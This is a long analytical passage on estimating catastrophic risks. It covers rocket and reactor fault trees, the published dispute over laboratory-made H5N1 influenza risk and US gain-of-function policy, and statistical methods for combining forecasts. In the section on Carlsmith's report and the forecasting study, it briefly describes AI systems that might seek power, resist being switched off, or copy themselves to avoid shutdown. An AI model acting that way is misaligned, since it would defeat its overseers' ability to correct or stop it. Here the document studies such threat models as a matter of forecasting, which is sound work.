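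Other rockets had similar early trouble. Cross and Vesely explain in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that risk assessments usually describe a mature vehicle, after tests and flights have exposed most of its faults. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the total risk at the start was about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Soyuz family and three times for the American Atlas. The two were about equal for Delta, whose designers had replaced the unreliable parts of an older rocket. For all the vehicles they studied, the chance of failure fell by half after about 40 flights, because engineers fixed each fault once it had caused an accident. Planners can use these ratios to add a safety margin to the estimate for a new rocket, but they can't do the same for a technology whose first serious failure might leave no chance to fix the fault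 and try again.

### What fault trees are good for

A fault tree can be useful even if the total probability it gives is wrong. Benjamin and colleagues consider the method generally effective at finding dangerous combinations of component failures. Engineers can then rank the causes, and the order will stay the same even if all the failure rates are too low by a similar factor. The Reactor Safety Study, for example, drew attention to small coolant leaks and operator mistakes when regulators were concentrating on the rupture of large pipes. Both played a part at Three Mile Island, where coolant escaped through a valve that had stuck open.

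NASA was slow to learn the value of ranking risks. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* describes the agency's early preference for good design over quantitative risk analysis. One lesson it draws from the accident is that engineers should use such analysis to decide which risks to tackle first. Hamlin found that the danger hardly fell during the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with its main causes. Once the two disasters made those causes obvious, redesigns helped reduce the risk almost tenfold over the whole programme.

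A ranking of weak points, like an estimate of total risk, leaves out causes that nobody has thought of. Fault trees are much worse at capturing interactions between parts that have no working connection, such as the insulating foam that fell from Columbia's fuel tank and punctured the wing. Some years before that accident, NASA had stopped using Freon to apply the foam, to comply with a government directive. More debris then began to hit the Shuttle, and the total risk rose by about 80 per cent, according to the retrospective analysis. Engineers ranking the Shuttle's weak points before the change would have had no reason to include it.

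## Why did estimates of the risk from laboratory-made influenza differ so widely?

The two early analyses of the Space Shuttle differed by a factor of about 30. Scientists' estimates of the risk from laboratory-made influenza, published in 2014 and 2015, differed by a factor of about 40 million, even though they all started from the same accident records.

By the start of 2012, research groups in the Netherlands and the United States had made bird flu transmissible between ferrets, which virologists use as a model for people. The strain, H5N1, rarely infects humans but has killed more than half of those known to have caught it. The experiments were an example of gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen a new property, such as the ability to spread more easily. The researchers wanted to learn which natural viruses might start a pandemic, but critics feared that an infected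 laboratory worker would start one.

Both sides estimated the risk by multiplying the chance that somebody in a laboratory becomes infected in a given year by the chance that the infection then spreads around the world. Multiplying the result by the number of people a pandemic would kill gives the expected number of deaths per year.

### Four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years

The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the health security expert Thomas Inglesby made the best-known high estimate in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). They took their infection rate from reports by American laboratories that handle especially dangerous pathogens. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, reported four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years of work, or about 0.2 per cent per laboratory per year.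 *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) had already used the same figure.

| Quantity | Low | High | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infection, per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.2% | Accident reports |
| Chance that an infection spreads worldwide | 5% | 60% | Models of epidemics |
| Share of the world's population infected | 24% | 38% | Past influenza pandemics |
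| Share of infected people who die | 1% | 60% | A much weakened H5N1 virus; recorded human cases of H5N1 |
| **Chance of a pandemic, per laboratory-year** | 0.01% | 0.1% | |
| **Deaths in a pandemic** | 20 million | 1.6 billion | |
| **Expected deaths, per laboratory-year** | 2,000 | 1.6 million | |

The last two rows come from *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2015). The original article gave 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, with an expected loss of 2,000 to 1.4 million. The lower figures were inconsistent, because a 0.01 per cent chance of 2 million deaths is an expected loss of 200, not 2,000. The lower number of deaths was ten times too small, so correcting it left the lower expected loss unchanged.

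Lipsitch and Inglesby offered the calculation as an illustration and asked others to challenge it. They thought it might be too high because most of this work takes place in laboratories with extra safeguards, and because a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. It might also be too low, because the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other levels of containment, while the four infections come only from level 3 laboratories.

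### From one in a thousand to one in 33 billion

Ron Fouchier, who led the ferret research at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, replied in January 2015 that general accident records were of little use for judging the risk at his own laboratory. His staff worked through gloves fitted to airtight cabinets, handled animals in pairs, were vaccinated against H5N1, and took an antiviral drug after any possible exposure. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, he lowered the risk estimate for each of these safeguards. The table shows how he got from Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures to his own.

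| Fouchier's change | Lowers the risk by a factor of | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only infections with viruses: none, which he treats as fewer than one | 4 | Accident reports |
| Counts per worker, for a laboratory with 10 workers instead of the average 34 | 3.4 | Accident reports |
| Sealed cabinets, protective equipment, training, working in pairs | 10 | Assumed |
| Vaccination | 2.9 | A vaccine that is 65% effective |
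| Antiviral drug after an exposure | 5 | A drug that is 80% effective |
| A vaccinated and treated worker gives off less virus | 100 | Assumed, with references to earlier studies |
| Quarantine | 100 | About 100 contacts reduced to one or none |
| The virus has adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | Assumed |

The first five changes give an estimate of less than one infection in a million years. With the other three, Fouchier expected an infection to spread to somebody else less than once in 33 billion years, and he called the risk negligible because the Earth is only about 5 billion years old. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures imply one pandemic for every 1,000 to 10,000 years of work by a single laboratory.

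Both sides multiplied correctly, apart from the slip in the death toll. The three round numbers in the table, 10, 100 and 100, together account for a factor of 100,000 in the difference between the estimates. The different readings of the accident records account for a factor of only about 14.

Even that smaller difference is open to question. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, point out that if nobody has seen an event in a given number of laboratory-years, its true rate could still be as high as three divided by that number, since there would then be a 5 per cent chance of seeing none. For 2,044 laboratory-years, that upper limit is 0.15 per cent, hardly lower than the 0.2 per cent they had started with. They also object to counting everyone with permission to enter a laboratory, since some may spend little time there.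 Laboratories at the US government's infectious disease institute recorded hours actually worked, and had three infections in 634,500 hours, or about one per 100 full-time years. The reports Fouchier used record four infections in 70,000 person-years, a rate about 170 times lower.

Fouchier added that nobody had caught an infection in a decade of this kind of research on influenza. But he wrote that only "just over a handful" of laboratories had worked on airborne transmission of bird flu. If six laboratories had worked for ten years at an infection rate of 0.2 per cent per laboratory per year, the chance of no infections would have been 89 per cent, so the lack of infections is compatible with either estimate.

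### Safeguards that fail together

Multiplying the effects of safeguards in this way is valid only if each works just as well when the others have failed. Quarantine and prompt treatment both work only if somebody notices that a worker may have caught the virus. Klotz and Sylvester cite a computer simulation of an escape in the Netherlands in which the chance that nobody noticed was 5 to 15 per cent. If 5 per cent of infections go unnoticed, even perfect quarantine and a perfect drug can reduce the risk of spread by a factor of only 20. Vaccination still helps when an infection goes unnoticed, but Lipsitch and Inglesby's best guess is that it makes an infected person only 1.7 times less infectious. Together, these safeguards would reduce the risk by a factor of 34, whereas Fouchier's figure was 10,000.

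Fouchier's equipment had electronic monitoring, so his staff might miss fewer exposures. But for quarantine and treatment alone to reduce the risk by a factor of 10,000, the staff would have to miss no more than one infection in 10,000. Lipsitch and Inglesby quote a review of laboratory infections that found no direct cause for most of them, which suggests that workers often don't know they have had an accident.

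Workers can also take a virus out of the laboratory by mistake. In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disclosed three incidents in which staff had sent material out of high-containment laboratories. Staff wrongly believed that samples of anthrax and Ebola were no longer infectious, and did not know that another sample contained dangerous bird flu. The first laboratory's airtight cabinets do not protect people in the receiving laboratory, who may be unvaccinated and have no reason to take precautions. Fouchier correctly answered that none of these incidents led to an infection, but his calculation left out the evidence they provide about how safeguards fail.

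Lipsitch and Inglesby also accuse Fouchier of counting some protection twice. The laboratories in the accident records already used vaccines and prompt treatment against many of their pathogens, so the 0.2 per cent partly reflects those measures. Fouchier was right that his cabinets and training should lower the estimate, and they agree. If we grant him the full factor of 10 for these and the factor of 34 for vaccination, quarantine and treatment, Lipsitch and Inglesby's range falls to between about 1 in 3 million and 1 in 300,000 a year. That is far less alarming but still about 100,000 times Fouchier's estimate.

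In April 2015, *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"* (Fouchier, 2015) accepted three of the criticisms: the factor of 10 needed further analysis, vaccines were not readily available for some of the strains in such research, and laboratory safety measures could not stop somebody from deliberately removing a virus. Fouchier did not revise his estimate. A figure as small as one in 33 billion years is also open to the objection made to the collider reports, that the chance of an error in the reasoning is much greater than the risk it estimates.

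Different assumptions about human error can make formal analyses disagree just as widely. The US Department of Homeland Security commissioned a risk assessment for a planned animal disease laboratory in Kansas. Klotz and Sylvester report that the first version implied about a 70 per cent chance that foot-and-mouth virus would escape and cause an infection within 50 years. The department later reduced the estimate to 0.11 per cent, more than 600 times lower. A National Research Council committee rejected the new figure, partly because it relied on "overly optimistic and unsupported estimates of human error rates".

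### How dangerous would the virus be?

Fouchier also thought that Lipsitch and Inglesby had exaggerated the number of deaths. The 60 per cent death rate for H5N1 comes from confirmed cases, and people with mild infections may never have been tested. He added that none of the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had died. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that there were only six such ferrets, and that no deaths among six is compatible with a death rate of up to 46 per cent. They also thought there was little evidence that many mild human cases had gone unrecorded, though they did not consider the question settled.

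Lipsitch and Inglesby's best reply is that if the ferret results are a poor guide to humans, the research is less risky but also less useful. Researchers had justified the ferret studies as a way to predict which viruses threaten people, and Fouchier had once described his virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Lipsitch and Inglesby suppose that only a quarter of the viruses made this way would be dangerous to people. The risk would then fall by a factor of four, but three out of four warnings based on the research would be false alarms. A factor of four is also very small compared with the factor of 40 million between the two estimates.

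### One laboratory or thirty

Lynn Klotz, a scientist at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, accepted Fouchier's infection rate for the sake of argument and applied it to more laboratories. If p is the yearly chance of an infection in one laboratory, the chance of at least one infection in n laboratories over y years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿʸ. *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time* (Klotz 2015) gives results for three infection rates.

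| Yearly chance of an infection in one laboratory | One laboratory, ten years | Thirty laboratories, ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2%, from accident reports | 2% | 45% |
| 0.02%, Klotz's guess for a very careful laboratory | 0.2% | 5.8% |
| 0.0001%, from Fouchier | 0.001% | 0.03% |

Even on Fouchier's figure, the chance of an infection somewhere is 0.0003. Klotz then assumed that an infection has a 10 per cent chance of starting a pandemic, and that a pandemic would kill 140 million people. The expected loss is then 4,200 lives over ten years, or 14 a year for each laboratory. Klotz remarked that no ethics board would approve a study that it expected to kill 14 people a year.

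Fouchier objected to Klotz's figures of 30 laboratories and 10 per cent. In a longer response in the Foundation for Vaccine Research's *Where Should the Red Lines Be Drawn?* (2015), Klotz explained that he had meant research on coronaviruses as well as influenza. The number of laboratories affects his estimate much less than the probability of onward transmission does. With six laboratories, his estimate of 4,200 deaths would fall to 840. If he had instead kept the 30 laboratories and used Fouchier's highest estimate for onward transmission, 3 in 100,000, it would fall to about one.

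Klotz accepted only half of Fouchier's calculation, and nearly all of the 4,200 deaths depend on the half he rejected. He rejected it because vaccination, drugs and monitoring are measures inside the laboratory, and they have already failed if a worker goes home with an infection that nobody has noticed. From then on, the spread depends mostly on the virus. This seems right for unnoticed infections, which are also the most likely to start a pandemic.

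Klotz wrote in a later letter that "Intuitively, this million-year claim seems dubious." He had also calculated that the claim implies a 63 per cent chance of at least one infection in a million years, but this is true of any constant rate of one in a million a year, so it doesn't help to decide whether the rate is right.

### The commissioned assessment

Lipsitch and Inglesby had asked for a quantitative assessment by people with no stake in the result. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) commissioned one from a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, according to *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), a report by the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government.

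Gryphon's lead investigator presented the results in January 2016 in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016). The eight-month study covered accidents, deliberate misuse and benefits, and was more systematic than the exchange of letters. But Gryphon did not have enough data on laboratory accidents to estimate the risk itself, so it estimated only how much the risk changes when a laboratory works with a modified virus instead of a natural one.

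This kind of comparison can help people decide which experiments need the most care, much as engineers use a fault tree to rank the weak points of a reactor. But it could not settle the argument between Fouchier and his critics, because even if a modified virus is ten times as risky as a natural one, the danger could be large or negligible, depending on the risk from the natural virus.

Gaps in the accident data kept Gryphon from giving an absolute figure for the risk. In the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *An Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific RA* (2016), Klotz used mostly Gryphon's numbers to estimate a 1.8 in 100,000 chance that ten laboratories would cause a pandemic in ten years. That is about 1 in 5.6 million per laboratory-year, which is about 550 times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure and 6,000 times higher than Fouchier's higher one. Klotz's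 estimate is probably better than either, but it is subject to the same gaps in the data.

People also disagreed about what to compare the research with, and a precise estimate of the risk of escape would not have settled this. Fouchier compared it with nature, which has produced an influenza pandemic about every 30 years. Lipsitch, in comments that the Foundation for Vaccine Research reprinted, wanted to compare it with safer influenza research on the same budget. He gave the example of an antibiotic that treats a deadly infection but causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. The drug looks excellent compared with no treatment, but poor compared with another drug that works as well without the side effect.

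### US policy from 2014 to 2026

*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* describes the first restriction, a voluntary 60-day pause that 39 influenza researchers agreed to in January 2012 but did not end until a year later. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax, smallpox and bird flu in government laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. Gryphon's study was part of the review that followed.

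The government lifted the pause in December 2017, when it introduced special reviews for some of this research. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the reviews covered pathogens "likely" to be highly transmissible and "likely" to be highly virulent. Officials did not put a number on "likely" in either case. A broader policy followed in 2024.

In May 2025, Executive Order 14292 suspended federal funding for research of this kind, and NIH began to suspend or end projects. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, replaced the earlier policies and made the funding ban permanent for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. The ban covers work that aims to make a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, or has a substantial risk of doing so, if the result could seriously harm society. Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic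 of such work, concludes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) that the ban includes experiments like Fouchier's. The ban does not yet cover private funding.

Research that only has the potential to produce such a pathogen must go to an independent review body. The policy defines "potential" as a "non-trivial likelihood" in the judgement of relevant experts. It excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely, but does not specify the boundary between the two. Agencies have 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue detailed rules. The 2025 suspension remains in force until they have done so and the review system is in place.

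This likelihood is the chance that an experiment produces a more dangerous pathogen. Fouchier and his critics had mostly argued about the chance that a pathogen escapes, which has little bearing on whether the ban applies. Excellent safeguards therefore don't seem to exempt a laboratory. The American Society for Microbiology thinks the policy will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the country should invest in facilities and training so that scientists can do the research safely. How much safer that investment would make the research depends on the number that Fouchier had to assume.

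## How can a rough estimate be improved?

People often start to improve a rough estimate by splitting the risk into steps. The main advantage is that other people can then challenge each number separately. Fouchier had no measurements for several of his safeguards, but he listed them one by one, so Lipsitch and Inglesby could say which numbers they doubted and how much each one mattered.

### Splitting a risk into steps

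In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the probability that people permanently lose control to AI systems by 2070. The worry is that money, computing power and influence help with almost any goal, so a capable system with the wrong goal might try to acquire them and to stop people from switching it off. Carlsmith divided the path to this outcome into six steps and gave each a conditional probability, meaning its probability if all the earlier steps have happened. He worked at Open Philanthropy, which funded research on AI risk.

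Open Philanthropy also asked outside reviewers for their estimates, which Carlsmith collected in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same questions to superforecasters, and Carlsmith reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023). The table shows Carlsmith's estimates, the superforecasters' medians, and the answers of two reviewers who disagreed strongly, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the philosopher David Thorstad.

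| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 80% | 77% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 58% | 75% | 0.1% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 90% | 30% |
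| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% | 95% | 0.5% |
| This destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 40% | 98% | 98% |
| **Product of the steps** | 5% | 0.2% | 44% | 0.00002% |
| **Overall probability given** | 5%, later over 10% | 1% | 65% | 0.00002% |

The superforecasters thought the first three steps more likely than Carlsmith did. They disagreed with him most about whether a costly failure would grow until people lost power for good. Replacing his 40 per cent for that step with their 5 per cent would lower his total from 5 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. Anyone trying to settle the disagreement should therefore study how well people could contain a system already causing trouble. The last step is partly a question of ethics, and Carlsmith was reluctant to defer to forecasters on it.

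Thorstad's low total comes mostly from the third and fifth steps. In his review he asked for a better argument that very different AI systems would all seek power (instrumental convergence). *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that none of the leading defences of this idea establishes it in a form strong enough to support the conclusion. A reader could accept all his criticisms and still think the question open. But even if that reader gave the third step 20 per cent and kept Thorstad's other numbers, the total would be only 0.004 per cent, because he also thinks a permanent loss of power is very unlikely.

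Carlsmith warned readers not to rely on his 5 per cent estimate. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the total ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood. Multiplying the steps' probabilities also gives only a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen without all six steps, for example if somebody built such a system out of curiosity. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent but did not say which steps had changed, so readers could no longer check it one step at a time.

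### When the steps depend on each other

Kokotajlo and the superforecasters both gave a higher overall probability than their estimates for the individual steps imply. For the superforecasters, this may be partly because the median of several people's totals need not equal the product of their medians for each step. But we would also expect this gap if people treat the steps as more independent than they are.

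The standard example of the multiple-stage fallacy is Nate Silver's 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver divided the race into six stages and gave Trump a 50 per cent chance of passing each. Yudkowsky points out in *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy* that once Trump had passed four of the stages, Silver's numbers implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two. Prediction markets put his chance at 74 per cent.

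Suppose, for example, that a new candidate is equally likely to be strong, with a 90 per cent chance of passing each of six stages, or weak, with a 10 per cent chance. The candidate's overall chance of passing any given stage is then 50 per cent. Multiplying six 50 per cent chances gives 1.6 per cent, but the actual chance of passing all six stages is about 27 per cent, or half of 0.9⁶. A candidate who has passed four stages is almost certainly strong, and so has about an 81 per cent chance of passing the last two.

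Conditional probabilities are meant to take care of this, but people find them hard to judge. Yudkowsky argues that imagining a surprising success changes our minds much less than seeing one. He adds that people avoid numbers close to 0 or 100 per cent, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by listing more steps. His most scornful example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing dead people for later revival, will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional, and that he would like to see more examples of people using the method, and whether it had helped them, before anyone called it a fallacy. That is reasonable, since some outcomes do need many things to happen. As Carlsmith says, an argument with few steps can hide this.

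One way to check a rough estimate is to apply the same reasoning to the alternatives. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, do this with Silver's reasoning. All 17 candidates faced similar obstacles, so each would have had about a 2 per cent chance of winning. Those chances add up to roughly a third, but they should add up to 100 per cent because somebody had to win. Another check is to estimate the chance of the opposite outcome. Nate Soares, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, thought that humanity's survival was the outcome that needed many things to go right. Someone who lists six such things and gives each an 80 per cent chance will conclude that the chance of survival is 26 per cent. If the same person also accepts Carlsmith's list, which gives a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, at least one of the two lists is badly wrong.

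Carlsmith tried versions of his argument with three steps and with the steps stated as reasons for optimism, and made his numbers agree at about 5 per cent. He admitted this was a weak test, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six steps. Asking different people to estimate the total directly and by steps would be more informative.

Splitting a risk into steps does not provide evidence for any of them. Nate Silver later admitted that he had "acted like a pundit" in his forecast about Trump, whom the polls had long favoured. Wang (2016) agrees in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* that the forecast had no real statistical model behind it.

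### Ranges instead of single numbers

Someone who is unsure of a step in an estimate can give it a range of values instead of a single number. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, show how much difference this can make. They address Fermi's question of why we see no alien civilisations when the galaxy has so many stars. In their simplest example, the chance that a given star has a civilisation is the product of nine unknown factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If we use the midpoint, 0.1, for every factor, the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance that it has none would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴.

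Sandberg and colleagues instead had a computer repeatedly draw each factor at random from its range. The galaxy was empty in 21 per cent of the draws. The mean number of civilisations was still 100, but the median was only about 9, because a few very high draws pulled up the mean. When they drew from published estimates of the real factors, the median was 100 civilisations and the mean was 53 million.

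The gap between mean and median grows quickly with uncertainty. When many uncertain factors multiply, as titotal notes, the result tends towards a lognormal distribution, which looks like a bell curve if we plot it in powers of ten. If the standard deviation of that curve is s powers of ten, then

mean = median × 10^(1.15 s²).

When s is 1, the mean is 14 times the median, and when s is 2, it is about 40,000 times the median. The gap is smaller for a probability, which can't exceed 1, but it can still be very large.

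*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* applies the method to a version of Carlsmith's steps. Its author asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each step. Multiplying the average answers gives an 18.7 per cent chance of catastrophe if people build human-level AI. The author then made 5,000 combinations, taking the estimate for each step from a randomly chosen respondent. About half of the combinations gave a risk below 3 per cent, and about one in twenty gave a risk of 50 per cent or more. The essay's headline figure is 1.6 per cent, the geometric mean of the 5,000 results.

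The probability of a catastrophe is the simple mean of the possible risks, not the geometric mean. If the risk is either 0.1 per cent or 20 per cent and we have no idea which, the simple mean is about 10 per cent. The geometric mean is 1.4 per cent, and an insurer who based premiums on it would go bankrupt. Sampling the probability of each step independently hardly changes the simple mean, because the mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means. The method therefore does little to lower the estimated risk from AI. It can still help explain an empty galaxy, because Sandberg and colleagues wanted to know how likely it is that our galaxy has no other civilisations. That probability can be high even when the mean number of civilisations is large, since a few possibilities with huge numbers of civilisations can raise the mean.

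*'Dissolving' AI Risk* acknowledges that the simple mean is much higher and that people could dispute which average to use. Its better point is that a single figure hides the difference between a moderate risk and an even chance of living in a very safe or a very dangerous world. Drawing the estimate for each step from a different person also loses the connection between one person's answers. For example, a respondent who thinks AI is hard to make safe may also think it is hard to stop. Asked directly for the overall risk, respondents gave an average of 23.2 per cent.

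### Choosing and weighting experts

One person's range may be too narrow, and other people can help correct it. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. But a simple median gives the same weight to people who know the limits of their knowledge and people who don't.

The mathematician Roger Cooke, then at Delft University of Technology, developed a method for telling them apart. Besides the questions that matter, the organisers ask each expert a set of test questions from the same field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, the expert gives three values: one that the true answer has a 5 per cent chance of falling below, one it is equally likely to be above or below, and one it has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5 per cent of the true answers will fall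 in the lowest of the four resulting intervals, 45 per cent in each of the middle two, and 5 per cent in the highest. Here is how two imaginary experts might do on ten test questions.

| | Lowest interval | Second | Third | Highest | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Expert B is overconfident, since six of the ten answers fell outside B's ranges, which should have contained nine. Cooke multiplies this score by a second one that rewards narrow ranges, because an expert could otherwise do well by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The product is the expert's weight, and an expert with poor enough calibration may get no weight. Even if B's score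 for narrowness were three times A's, A's weight would be about 150 times B's.

Abigail Colson and Cooke tested this in 2017 on 33 studies. They set the weights using some of the test questions and scored the combined forecasts on the rest. The weighted forecasts did better than equally weighted ones in 26 of the 33 studies because they were about twice as informative, although their calibration was slightly worse.

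Cooke's method depends on finding test questions that require the same skill as the real ones. Such questions can be found for a volcano or a failing dam. For human extinction there are only substitutes, such as questions about next year's AI systems, and people's accuracy on the tournament's early questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks. Cooke's scores could still show who gives ranges that are far too narrow.

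### Discussion and its limits

Experts can also learn from one another before anyone combines their answers. In the early 1950s researchers at the RAND Corporation devised the Delphi method, in which experts answer privately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again. Anonymity is meant to stop people from deferring to the most senior or most talkative member. In an early trial, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple American arms production. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and their last from 167 to 360.

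Nobody knows whether the final range contained the right number. Experts may converge because they have shared information or because they dislike standing out. So it is best to keep their first private answers and ask anyone who changes an answer what persuaded them.

The Forecasting Research Institute's longer study of AI risk gave people an unusually good chance to persuade one another. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call it an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31.

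The median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent in the worried group and rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent among the sceptics. Many participants said that something other than the discussion had changed their minds.

One of the most decisive questions the participants proposed was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics were not convinced by theoretical arguments for such behaviour but said that a demonstration would shift their views. The worried group would be relieved if years of progress passed without one. But the researchers expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the two groups.

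An important question can still do little to reduce disagreement. If the worried participants already expect the alarming result, seeing it will hardly raise their estimate of the risk. The sceptics might react strongly to it, but they think it unlikely, so the expected change in their estimate is small. The worried group's best questions were mostly about whether researchers could make AI systems safe, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Forecasts about AI's effect on the economy over the next few years, which people often argue about, mattered little to either group.

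Much of the disagreement was about the more distant future. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping events was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that the arrival of humans often led to the extinction of less intelligent species. The worried group also put more trust in multi-step arguments. One reader suggested that people who predict a break with the past have to rely on theory because the historical record supports the opposite view. Another thought this was probably right, but replied that an argument is unlikely to be strong enough if it fails to persuade people with a good forecasting record.

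The study later appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). It suggests that more debate is unlikely to turn such a disagreement into a single reliable number, though people with less settled views might have learned more from the discussion.

### Which average?

Someone who has to act may still want one number. The simple average of 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent is about 10 per cent. Another method is to take the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 20 per cent is odds of 0.25, because the event is a quarter as likely to happen as not, and 0.12 per cent is odds of about 0.0012. Their geometric mean is 0.017, which is a probability of 1.7 per cent.

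The simple average makes sense if one group is right and we have no idea which. Averaging the odds makes more sense if both groups are trying to measure the same thing, with errors that multiply or divide the odds. It has mostly done better in tests on ordinary forecasting questions, but few of those questions were about events with a probability of one in a thousand or less.

Very low estimates can greatly reduce the average based on odds but barely change the simple average. If the sceptics had said 0.00012 per cent, a thousand times less, the simple average would still be 10 per cent, but the average based on odds would fall from 1.7 to about 0.05 per cent. This sensitivity is a serious weakness, because the institute's "1 in X" experiment moved the public's answers by even larger factors. The simple average, however, depends almost entirely on the highest estimates. It seems the better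 starting point for calculating expected loss, provided that somebody has first asked whether those estimates are too high.

### Correcting the highest estimate

In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described a general reason to suspect the highest estimate on a list, and called it the optimizer's curse. Suppose that several projects are all worth nothing, and that an analyst's estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 and is as likely to be too low as too high. The highest of three estimates will still be 0.85 on average, and the highest of ten will be 1.54. Whoever picks the project with the highest estimate should therefore expect it to be worth less than estimated.

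The standard correction moves each estimate towards the typical value for things of its kind, and moves less reliable estimates further. In 2011, Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, recommended this correction for estimates of how much good a charity does. What we expect before seeing the estimate, based on similar cases, is called the prior. If the prior and the estimate's errors both follow bell curves, the corrected estimate is a weighted average of the typical value and the original estimate. The typical value's weight is one divided by the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the prior, and the original estimate's weight is one divided by the variance of its errors.

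Adjusting estimates toward the typical result can leave an extravagant claim with a lower estimate than a modest one. Suppose charities achieve 0 on average on some scale, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the standard error of each estimate is as large as the estimate itself. An estimate of 1 then shrinks to 0.5, but an estimate of 10 shrinks to about 0.1.

For catastrophes it is easier to work in powers of ten. Suppose the median probability for threats of a certain kind is one in a million, or 10⁻⁶, with a standard deviation of one power of ten. An analyst estimates the probability of one such threat at 1 in 100, or 10⁻², and errors in estimates like this have a standard deviation of two powers of ten. The prior gets a weight of 1 and the estimate a weight of ¼, so the corrected median is

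(−6 × 1 − 2 × ¼) / 1¼ = −5.2 powers of ten,

or about 1 in 160,000. The remaining variance is 1 / 1¼, or 0.8. By the earlier formula, the mean is about eight times the median, at roughly 5 in 100,000, or 1 in 19,000. A calculation of expected loss should use the mean, so the correction lowers the risk by a factor of about 190. The median alone would suggest a factor of 1,600.

The next table shows what happens if the prior or the error has a different spread. The prior median is still one in a million, and the analyst's estimate is still 1 in 100.

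| Spread of the prior, in powers of ten | Spread of the error | Corrected median | Corrected mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,700 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 110 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 in 630 | 1 in 80 |

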